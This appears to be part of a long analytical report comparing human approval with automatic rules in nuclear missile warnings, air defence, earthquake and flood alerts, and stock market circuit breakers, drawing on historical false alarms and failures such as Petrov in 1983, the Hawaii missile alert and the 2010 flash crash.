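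NORAD changed its software to catch the error, but the change failed when the fault returned on June 6, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. The command posts also kept a voice line open so that one centre could immediately overrule another's false display, an arrangement called "Voice Tell" in a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980).

NORAD later stopped sending test messages formatted like attack warnings and added a screen that showed what it was transmitting. The Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. SAC told its duty officer to compare the two sources under most conditions before alerting the bombers. NORAD's commander also began personally releasing all outgoing warning messages. In a real attack, these new confirmation steps for warnings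 and bomber precautions would have used up some of the minutes that SAC's old rule was meant to save.

### September 1983: a satellite alarm before radar could help

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that received the alarm. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and he couldn't launch anything. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), the system had already passed the alert to the general staff automatically. Petrov had less than five minutes to decide, and he reported the warning as a false alarm.

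*Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) gives two of Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 missile warning false: a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing.

The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because radar can't see a distant missile until it rises above the Earth's curve. For the American radars, that meant about halfway through the flight. If Soviet radars had similar limits, their screens would also have been empty in the first five minutes of a real attack. Petrov had to rely mainly on what he expected an attack to look like. About 23 minutes passed before he could be sure, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022).

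Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that caused the satellite's software to classify it as rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union later added a satellite in a different orbit to cross-check such detections.

### January 1995: a notice that didn't arrive

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rise from the coast of Norway. It resembled the opening of an American attack, in which one submarine missile might arrive ahead of the rest. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, which connects the president to his commanders.

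Within minutes, the operators could see from the rocket's path that it was heading away from Russia. The most useful independent evidence was Norway's notice of the launch, which Russia had received weeks earlier but which never reached the radar crews. Norway and Russia later changed how they passed on such notices, which was much cheaper than adding another sensor.

### Did people prevent a war?

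Brown told Carter in June 1980 that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater also credited the people in the system with correcting its electronic errors. Neither claim separates the officers' judgement from the evidence they had in front of them.

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 are better evidence for separate sensors than for human judgement. Both times, the direct sensor data showed no attack, so a simple automatic rule that ignored any warning those data did not confirm would have reached the same conclusion as the people involved. People still contributed by telephoning one another and noticing that the numbers made no sense.

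Petrov's case is the best evidence for judgement, because he had little else to rely on. But his reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. Specialists disagree about what his report changed, and Petrov himself apparently never claimed to have saved the world. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had received a report of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, points out that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a strike and retaliate afterwards. On that view, several further steps stood between a mistaken report and a launch.

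A larger difficulty is that every alarm so far has been false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have the same perfect record. The cases therefore give some idea of how often confirmers reject false alarms, but not of how often they would approve a true one. Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem when they asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

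Even the record on false alarms is weaker evidence than it appears. None of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 led to a missile attack conference. If the threats were independent, the true rate could still have been as high as 2% per threat at the 95% confidence level, or about two mistaken calls to the president a year. No such conference had taken place before 1979 either, which lowers that upper limit, but calculating by how much would require counts of earlier threats.

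The known cases are also a selective sample. The public learned of the May 1980 incident only when the government released Brown's memo decades later, and a mistake that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Conditions mattered too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the two countries. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or Soviet missile tests.

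### Air defence, with seconds or minutes to decide

Air defence has the opposite selection bias. Investigators study the occasions when a crew fired at the wrong aircraft, but there is little public record of the many occasions when a crew correctly held fire. The four cases below can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show what the confirmers lacked.

On July 3, 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and had transmitted a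 military code. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless. Time was short, but the Vincennes had the correct information. Its crew lacked training in checking reports under stress and a display that made changes in altitude easy to see.

The Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar and killed both airmen. Britain's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They lacked the codes for one method of identifying friendly aircraft and had poor links to other units. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft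 if the crew had waited. On April 2, another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. An Iranian air defence unit shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned its equipment correctly, so the airliner appeared to approach from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the coordination centre. He fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. The rules forbade firing without approval, so he should have held fire when no reply came, but nothing in the equipment prevented him from firing. Canada's inquiry criticised Iran's account as incomplete. If Iran's account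 is right, the operator lacked time and correct information, and his unit had failed at a setup procedure that training should have covered.

In the latest case, on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. The ship's crew was in the middle of a long campaign against Houthi forces in Yemen, who had been attacking with missiles and drones, and it mistook the jets for incoming missiles. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the ship. It found faults in the systems for identifying friendly aircraft, too little training with the rest of the carrier group, and a team that failed to correct its captain's mistaken view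 of the situation. The crew again had little time, but better training and communication could have supplied the missing evidence, because the carrier group knew its own jets were returning.

In all four air defence cases, a person had to approve firing, but this check did not stop the shot. The missile-warning officers of 1979 and 1980 could look at a second display or call another command post. The air defence crews had less time, and their second source of evidence was faulty, out of contact or misread.

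### When a weapon must fire before anyone can approve

Some attacks leave no time for human confirmation. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile that appears over the horizon, and several may arrive together. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows for this. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

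The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. It exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft or staffed bases by selecting and attacking targets themselves when attacks are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. The exemption covers targeting equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not people. The operator must be able to step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage.

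In practice this replaces the gate with a veto. People make the main decisions earlier, when they choose where to switch the weapon on, which targets it may attack and which areas are off limits. The veto is useful if a battle lasts several minutes and the operator sees the weapon picking wrong targets. It may not prevent the first wrong shot, and an operator with no independent evidence may not recognise the shot as wrong.

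### Commitments on nuclear use

Nuclear retaliation differs from missile interception because waiting doesn't let a warhead through and a mistaken launch can't be undone. The pressure to retaliate quickly comes from the fear of losing the weapons or the leaders who control them. The Soviet Union responded with a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive, it could begin a semi-automatic strike if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to send the launch commands.

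The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had joined neither statement by the start of 2026. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against it. None of these texts sets up inspections or specifies how much time or which sources of evidence a leader must have before deciding.

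The American, British and French wording covers more than the agreement between Biden and Xi because it includes the information that reaches the leader. The errors of 1979 and 1980 were all in that information. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so can't be certain they are right. If one such system combined satellite and radar data into a single verdict, it would sit behind every display, as the faulty chip did. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have no independent way to check the warning, unless the officers below could also see each sensor's data separately.

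## Deciding who may release a public warning

A public warning goes to everyone within reach, unlike a missile warning, which goes to a few commanders. Computers send earthquake alerts without human approval because the shaking is only seconds away. Floods and tsunamis usually leave minutes or hours, so governments tend to keep a person in charge of the warning. Officials withdrew a warning too soon in Chile in 2010, sent one too late in Valencia in 2024, and were asleep when someone asked for one in Kerr County, Texas, in 2025.

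### Seconds of notice before an earthquake

An earthquake early warning system detects an earthquake that has already started and sends a warning meant to arrive before the shaking. An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower, stronger S-waves, which do most of the damage. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Earthquakes and Tsunamis* gives their speeds as about 7 and 4 kilometres per second. Seismometers near the source pick up the P-waves, and software estimates the earthquake's location, its magnitude and the shaking to expect elsewhere.

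In Japan, computers automatically issue a public earthquake warning when they predict shaking of at least "5 lower" on a national scale from 0 to 7. At 5 lower, many people are frightened and want to hold on to something. The warning goes to every area with a predicted level of 4 or more, and the predictions can be off by about one level either way. Businesses can also subscribe to earlier, less certain forecasts, which some use to stop machinery.

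The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the American system, ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. Its *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* describes how licensed partners turn ShakeAlert messages into phone alerts or automatic actions. In California, phones receive an alert for earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more if the software predicts at least light shaking at their location.

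Nobody approves these messages because there is too little time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the nearest seismometer is 14 kilometres from the source, so the P-waves reach it after 2 seconds, and the software sends a warning 7 seconds later. That delay is realistic, since the Japan Meteorological Agency's list of its 2018 warnings, *平成30年（2018年）の緊急地震速報の提供状況*, gives 7.3 seconds for the Hokkaido earthquake that killed 43 people. By the time the warning goes out, the S-waves have travelled 36 kilometres. Anyone closer than that gets no notice, and someone 80 kilometres away gets 11 seconds.

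If a duty officer then takes 10 seconds to read the screen and click, the area without notice grows to a radius of 76 kilometres, more than four times as much ground, and the person at 80 kilometres gets one second. The places that lose their warning are those nearest the source, where the shaking is usually worst. Even without an officer, the system can be too slow. In a shallow earthquake under Fukushima Prefecture on April 11, 2011, people close to the source had no lead time.

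### Trains that brake on the signal

Machines can make better use of a few seconds' warning than people can. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, slows its trains automatically when a ShakeAlert warning arrives. When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck near Napa at about 3:20 a.m. in 2014, the braking system activated as designed, although no trains were running. BART also tests the link every quarter by sending a simulated earthquake alert to trains in passenger service, so it evidently considers the disruption from a false alarm minor.

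Most of the other automatic responses also cause little disruption if the alarm is false. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating* mentions protecting water supplies and opening fire station doors, which someone can close again if no earthquake comes.

Japan's bullet trains have the longest record of stopping automatically for earthquakes. Seismometers on the coast and beside the tracks cut power to the line, and the trains' emergency brakes then come on. During the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed. The system helps less when the earthquake is close. In October 2004, one struck almost beneath the line in Niigata Prefecture and derailed a train travelling at high speed, though nobody on board died.

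### When the alert is wrong

On December 4, 2025, people in Nevada and California received phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. ShakeAlert (2025) logged its first message at 8:07 a.m. The alerts reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed source (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*).

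The software had combined signals from five seismometers. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary analysis, attributes three of them to failing communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth seismometer was faulty, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. Because three of the stations shared one fault, the agreement among the five was weaker evidence than it looked, much as the false missile displays of June 1980 shared one chip. USGS's safeguards against such signals weren't enough. It is changing how the software recognises false triggers but still requires extremely fast alerts.

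Fang reported that the cancellation came several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* put the delay at roughly an hour. The delay mattered less than it would have for other hazards, because anyone who took cover could tell within a minute or two that no shaking had come.

Real earthquakes can also set off alerts in the wrong places. In June 2026 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, produced alerts around Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the first estimate of its size was too high. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe, who directs Nevada's seismological laboratory, said she would rather have an alert followed by mild or no shaking than miss one that mattered. She is working on a proposal to bring ShakeAlert to Nevada.

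Japan's best-documented false warning came from two small earthquakes that occurred at the same moment, 11:02 a.m. on January 5, 2018. One was a magnitude 4.4 earthquake off Ibaraki, on the Pacific coast, and the other was a magnitude 3.9 earthquake in western Toyama, on the other side of the country. The Japan Meteorological Agency's notice from that day, *平成30年1月5日11時02分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2018), explains that the software treated them as one. The software's first three estimates placed the source in Toyama. The fourth moved it to Ibaraki but still used the shaking recorded near Toyama. The Ibaraki earthquake would have had to be very large to shake instruments that far away so much.

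The Japan Times' *Earthquake warnings leave Kanto jolted* (2018) reports that the software estimated the magnitude at 6.4 and warned the Tokyo region and Fukushima to prepare for strong shaking. The highest shaking intensity recorded was 3. The agency already knew of the weakness, and its page *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning* lists simultaneous earthquakes among the events the system has difficulty separating.

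Engineers corrected the software in three ways. It now ignores a reading whose timing doesn't fit the estimated source, doesn't replace a good location with a later one from the same method, and keeps two earthquakes apart once its main location method has separated them. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's report to its review panel, *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会技術部会（第９回）の報告* (2019), the corrected software produced only a low-level forecast for Toyama and no public warning when the agency replayed the data from January 5. The replay shows that the software now handles that pair of earthquakes, but it can't show how many true warnings the new rules might suppress.

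An expert had raised that worry a month after the error. In the Japan Meteorological Agency's *「緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会」技術部会（第8回）の議事概要* (2018), the minutes of a technical meeting, one member said the mistake had at least been on the safe side and was more concerned that a new rule for rejecting unreliable estimates might block a warning. A software filter has the same trade-off as a human confirmer, but it works in milliseconds, and engineers can test it against past earthquakes before installing it.

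### Chile, February 2010: a warning withdrawn

In 2010, Chile's naval oceanographic service, SHOA, was responsible for judging whether a tsunami was coming, and the national emergency office, ONEMI, was responsible for telling the public. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck at 3:34 a.m. on February 27. Twelve minutes later, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued a warning that covered Chile, and SHOA sent ONEMI an alert at about 3:51.

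ONEMI did not order an evacuation. Its staff found the navy's messages unclear, and the earthquake had cut power and telephone lines across much of the country. At about 4:56 SHOA cancelled its alert. Waves had already hit several towns, and large ones kept arriving for hours. President Michelle Bachelet, who depended on the two agencies for information, told the public before dawn that there was no tsunami danger.

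The tsunami killed more than 150 people. Prosecutors charged officials from both agencies and the deputy interior minister, arguing that they had known enough to warn the coast. The case ended in a settlement in 2016 without a trial, so no court ruled on how many people an earlier order would have saved. Many residents survived because they took the earthquake itself as a warning and headed uphill as soon as the shaking stopped, without needing anyone's approval.

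Japan reduces the number of decisions to make during a tsunami. Because a simulation takes too long to run after an earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency runs simulations in advance for many locations and magnitudes. After an earthquake, it looks up the closest match and issues a warning within about three minutes. The agency needs longer to establish the exact size of an earthquake above magnitude 8, so it initially assumes the largest magnitude it has defined for the area and describes the expected wave only as "Huge" or "High". It adds heights once it knows more.

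If the first waves are smaller than expected while a warning is in force, Japan Meteorological Agency staff publish "Information pending" instead of the measured height, because a low number might persuade people to stay. SHOA's cancellation gave Chileans similar reassurance when the danger was far from over.

Chile changed its procedures after 2010 so that officials order people off the coast first and assess the threat afterwards. When a magnitude 8.3 earthquake struck in September 2015, about a million people evacuated, and the earthquake and tsunami together killed 15. The 2015 earthquake was smaller than the one in 2010 and came in the evening, when people were awake, so the change in procedure explains only part of the lower death toll.

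### Valencia, October 2024: a warning that came after the flood

Only the regional government of Valencia could send a phone alert for the floods of October 29, 2024. Its interior minister, Salomé Pradas, was in charge of the emergency. Spain's weather agency and the river authority supplied her with information.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level, for rain in part of the province |
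| About 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emails a flow of 1,686 cubic metres per second in the Poyo ravine, after about two and a half hours without an email about it |
| 8:11 p.m. | The regional government sends the phone alert |
| 8:28 p.m. | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, arrives at the emergency centre |

The Poyo ravine is dry for most of the year and runs through crowded suburbs south of Valencia. When the alert went out at 8:11 p.m., water was already in the streets and many people had drowned. The alert told people to avoid travelling in the province, but it didn't tell those on ground floors or in underground garages, where many of the victims died, to go upstairs. About 230 people died in the province.

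Accounts differ on who first asked for the alert. Witnesses told the investigating judge that the committee had discussed one well before 8 p.m. and argued over the wording. Pradas said in an early interview that she had not known the phone alert system existed until that evening. The judge, who opened a criminal investigation of Pradas and her deputy, has written that the alert was late and its content mistaken.

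The regional government's defence is that the river authority stopped passing on its data when they mattered most. This has some merit, since the committee spent much of the afternoon worrying about a dam elsewhere. But the judge also pointed to the weather warnings, the calls to the emergency number and the television pictures of flooded towns upstream. The committee also received the flow in writing, in an email at 6:43, and the alert still did not go out for another 88 minutes.

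### Kerr County, July 2025: nobody awake to approve

The forecast was better in Texas. On July 3, 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch for an area that included Kerr County, where summer camps line the Guadalupe River. At 1:14 a.m. on July 4 it issued a flash flood warning, which went to phones without any action by the county. At 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency, its most severe flash flood alert.

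The county had its own system for calling and texting residents. At 4:22 a.m. a volunteer firefighter who could see water over the road asked the sheriff's dispatcher to use it. The dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve the message. Some residents received one about an hour later, and others received nothing until after 10 a.m. The county could also have alerted every phone in the area through the federal system, but did not that morning.

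At a hearing on July 31, state lawmakers asked where the county's leaders had been. The emergency management coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep. The sheriff said he had been asleep until after 4 a.m., and the county judge, who is the county's chief executive, said he had been out of town. The county had no working arrangement for someone else to decide in their place. More than 115 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors from Camp Mystic.

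A faster answer at 4:22 would not have saved everyone. By then the river had flooded parts of Camp Mystic, and not everyone had acted on the 1:14 warning. Some people slept through it, others had no signal, and campers had no phones. In September Texas passed laws that require camps to have evacuation plans and flood-prone areas to have sirens. Both measures address how a warning reaches people, which was a separate problem from who approved it.

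### Hawaii, January 2018: one click to send, 38 minutes to correct

Hawaii's false missile alert was the opposite failure, because one officer could warn the whole state in a minute and the agency then struggled to retract the warning. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American alerting networks.

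At 8:05 a.m. on January 13, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone to the three officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between was the script for a real attack, including the sentence "this is not a drill". The day shift's supervisor had misunderstood the plan and wasn't there to oversee the drill.

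The officer at the terminal later said they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". They chose the template for a live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages. When the software prompted them to confirm that they wanted to send the alert, they clicked "yes". The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its staff could not judge whether the officer had really believed it was not a drill or had picked the wrong template by accident.

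The confirmation prompt would have failed whether the officer believed that a missile was coming, and so honestly answered yes, or had chosen the wrong template. Nothing in the prompt would have revealed the wrong choice, because it used the same wording for tests and real alerts and didn't show the text of the message again. The other officers in the room had heard "exercise" and knew that it was a drill, but no rule required anyone to ask them.

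The drills made a mistake more likely. The agency had run six missile drills in the eight days before the alert, far more than normal, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), which cites the FCC's final report.

The correction took much longer than the alert:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the staff realise that the alert is live |
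| 8:09 | The state's adjutant general tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:30 | They reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert system |
| 8:31 | An official begins to write the messages |
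| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching more phones and stations, but it did not remove the message from phones that already had it. The agency needed a second message to tell people that the danger was over, and it had never prepared one.

Hawaii took 38 minutes to send the correction even though it had full authority to do so, as *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (DHS OIG, 2018) confirmed. The staff knew they didn't need permission but wanted advice because the original alert had been so serious. Once they reached FEMA, everyone agreed on the right type of message in 45 seconds. Twenty minutes had gone by before the staff met to discuss a correction, and writing and sending it took 14 more. A prepared template would have saved most of those 14 minutes.

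The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) suspended its drills and introduced a two-person rule within hours of the false missile alert. Two trained officers must now sign in and validate every alert and test. The agency also wrote a template for correcting a false alert, required that supervisors be told of drills in advance, and asked its software supplier to separate test screens from live ones. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the final report makes about a dozen recommendations for preventing a repeat elsewhere.

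A two-person rule adds little delay when three officers are on duty, because a second officer can answer in seconds. In Hawaii, the second officer had heard what the first had missed. But in a county with one dispatcher on the night shift, the same rule could block a real warning for hours.

Other agencies also had trouble with their software. The city of Monterey Park, California, sent a live message when it meant to send a test, and Georgia's winter storm warning reached the public as a confusing notice about a civil emergency. Neither could cancel its message because their software had no cancel function. In 2015, FEMA had recommended that suppliers include preview and cancel functions, but it had not required them. After the inspector general's review, it agreed to require these functions in its agreements with the authorities that send alerts.

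### Do false alerts make people ignore later ones?

Officials who hesitate to issue a warning often fear that a false alarm will lead the public to ignore the next one. Most research on this concerns American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the recent rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. This is the strongest evidence for the fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, because it measures deaths rather than opinions. But it doesn't show what people were thinking, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis didn't account for.

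Survey evidence is less worrying. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that people had little idea how often local warnings were false. The actual false alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Such surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how often they take shelter.

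LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which people decided each night whether to salt the roads, with advice from a computer. People trusted and followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but the effect was modest, and slightly reducing the false alarms made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions more. This suggests that accurately describing a flood as "likely" in an alert may do more for public trust than checking for another half hour.

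None of these studies covers an event like Hawaii's, where a single error frightened a whole state. In testimony to a Senate committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) described widespread panic that the slow correction had made worse. A false alarm can therefore do harm even if everyone obeys the next warning. The testimony also suggests that a fast correction reduces this harm, so an agency that can retract a message within minutes can justify sending one on weaker evidence.

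### Rules to write before the emergency

With a written trigger, officials can send a warning based on a reading, without discussing it first. Valencia's government could have agreed in advance on a flow in the Poyo ravine that would trigger an alert to the towns downstream. Under that rule, the email at 6:43 p.m. would have been enough to send the alert. The rule would also need a default for missing data, because a ravine with no reports for two hours during a red warning may be empty or flooding, and officials would have to call someone who can see the water to find out.

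Delegated authority matters most at night. Kerr County could have let its dispatcher send the message and inform the supervisor afterwards, or given the supervisor five minutes to veto it. With the veto, the message requested at 4:22 would have gone out by 4:27 even if the supervisor had stayed asleep. This arrangement suits hazards where an unnecessary alert would only disturb people's sleep. An order to evacuate a hospital needs more checking because the evacuation itself can kill patients.

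Templates save time, but Hawaii's also made it easy to send a message without reading it. A flood template should include the action to take, such as going upstairs, so that the sender doesn't have to write the advice under pressure. It should leave the place blank so that the sender has to think about where the water is. Each template also needs a matching correction that goes out over the same channels, and staff should practise sending it.

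The public-warning cases, like those in air defence, are a selected sample, so they show how approval can fail but not how often it does. A county that drew lessons only from Kerr, where the warning was delayed, might make a false alarm like Hawaii's more likely.

A slow decision is also hard to distinguish from a poor forecast. Chile's officials received confusing messages from the navy, and Valencia's had a gap in the river data. Officials who delayed and forecasters both have good reason to blame each other. The clearest evidence of a slow decision is the time between when officials demonstrably had the information they needed and when the warning reached the public. That took 88 minutes in Valencia. In Kerr County, the first residents to be warned were reached about an hour after the firefighter's call.

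## Choosing between automatic and human-decided market halts

Exchanges halt trading when prices move too far or too fast. A halt gives traders time to correct errors, raise cash and reconsider, but anyone who urgently needs to sell must wait. A computer can call the halt under a fixed rule, or an official can decide. Traders who know the rule may change their behaviour before it applies, a complication that does not arise with floods and earthquakes.

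### Automatic halts in the United States

American exchanges use automatic halts for the whole market, for single stocks and for futures contracts. The market-wide circuit breakers depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. Single stocks have price bands, which block trades outside a set range around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, has a much shorter pause designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a given level.

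The thresholds for shares below come from *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. The CME row describes how the pause worked in 2010 for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500.

| Halt | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | Index falls 7% | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Index falls 13% | 15 minutes |
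| Market-wide, level 3 | Index falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| Single stock | Quotes stay at the edge of a band, 5%, 10% or 20% from the average for most stocks | 5 minutes |
| CME's short pause | The next trade would move the price more than 6 index points | 5 seconds |

After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall stops the whole market. Nobody has to approve these halts. The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

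### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software set the pace of selling by trading volume, without regard to price. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the E-mini fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. Buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

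CME's pause then stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, and more buyers than sellers came forward. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The investor's software kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery came from returning buyers rather than from an end to its selling.

A single event isn't enough to prove that the pause stopped the fall, since buyers might have returned anyway. But no official could have called this halt. The threshold was about 0.6% of the price, and prices can fall that far in less than a second. A person would have needed longer than the whole pause just to read the alert.

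The pause covered only futures. Individual shares had no similar pause, and many kept falling after the futures had steadied. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. The market-wide breakers, which then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, never triggered. The SEC approved automatic pauses for single stocks the following month.

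### Rules against discretion

Subrahmanyam (1995), in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*, asked whether a fixed rule or an official should stop trading. A year earlier, he had described the main danger of a rule. If a market will close once prices have fallen 10%, and they have already fallen 9%, an investor who may need cash tomorrow has a reason to sell now, before trading stops. If enough investors do the same, their selling causes the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. When an official can halt trading at any moment, traders have no fixed threshold to sell ahead of, and random timing would have a similar effect.

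An official can also consider evidence other than the price. If a company reports a large loss, its shares ought to fall, and a halt only postpones the fall. If a trader mistypes an order, as one at Citigroup did in May 2022, a halt gives other traders time to notice that nothing has happened to justify the new price. A price threshold treats both cases alike, but an official can read the company's announcement or telephone the trader.

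Leaving a market halt to human discretion makes it slower and less predictable. Dealers who stand ready to buy in a falling market take less risk if they know when trading will stop and for how long. The economist Lester Telser argued informally in 1981 that fixed price limits were better than discretionary halts for this reason. The person who decides may also have a stake in the decision. On the New York Stock Exchange, specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly in particular stocks, could ask for halts that protected them from losses or criticism.

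Known thresholds don't always attract trading. In Subrahmanyam's model (*The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, 1997), investors with better information trade less as a halt approaches, because a closed market would leave them unable to use what they know. In the model, this can raise trading costs for small investors. The empirical evidence is mixed. Studies reviewed by Guillaumie and colleagues found that thresholds attracted trading, known as the magnet effect, in Korea, in Taiwan mainly when prices were rising, and in India only when they were falling. An American study by Brogaard and Roshak found no magnet effect.

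Keeping halt thresholds secret may not help. A comparison of two European exchanges found that halts worked equally well whether or not the exchange published its thresholds, possibly because traders could estimate unpublished thresholds from past trades.

### China's four-day rule

China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index passed both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule. It passed both again on January 7, and the market closed 30 minutes after it opened, with only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and the index rose 2% the next day.

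China's thresholds were too close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to hurry. The American rule leaves six points between the first and second halts, and the second lasts only 15 minutes. Guillaumie and colleagues offer the rush to sell as a possible explanation for the fall, since Chinese shares were already under stress and might have fallen anyway.

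This is a good argument against a badly set rule, but a weak one for having an official call each halt. The regulator decided to withdraw the breaker after the market had closed, when it had the whole evening to think. An official who wanted to stop the panic during trading on January 7 would have had about 15 minutes to decide.

### Testing whether halts calm a market

Most researchers compare automatic halts with no halt, so their results help show whether a market should have halts but provide little evidence on whether a rule or a person should call them.

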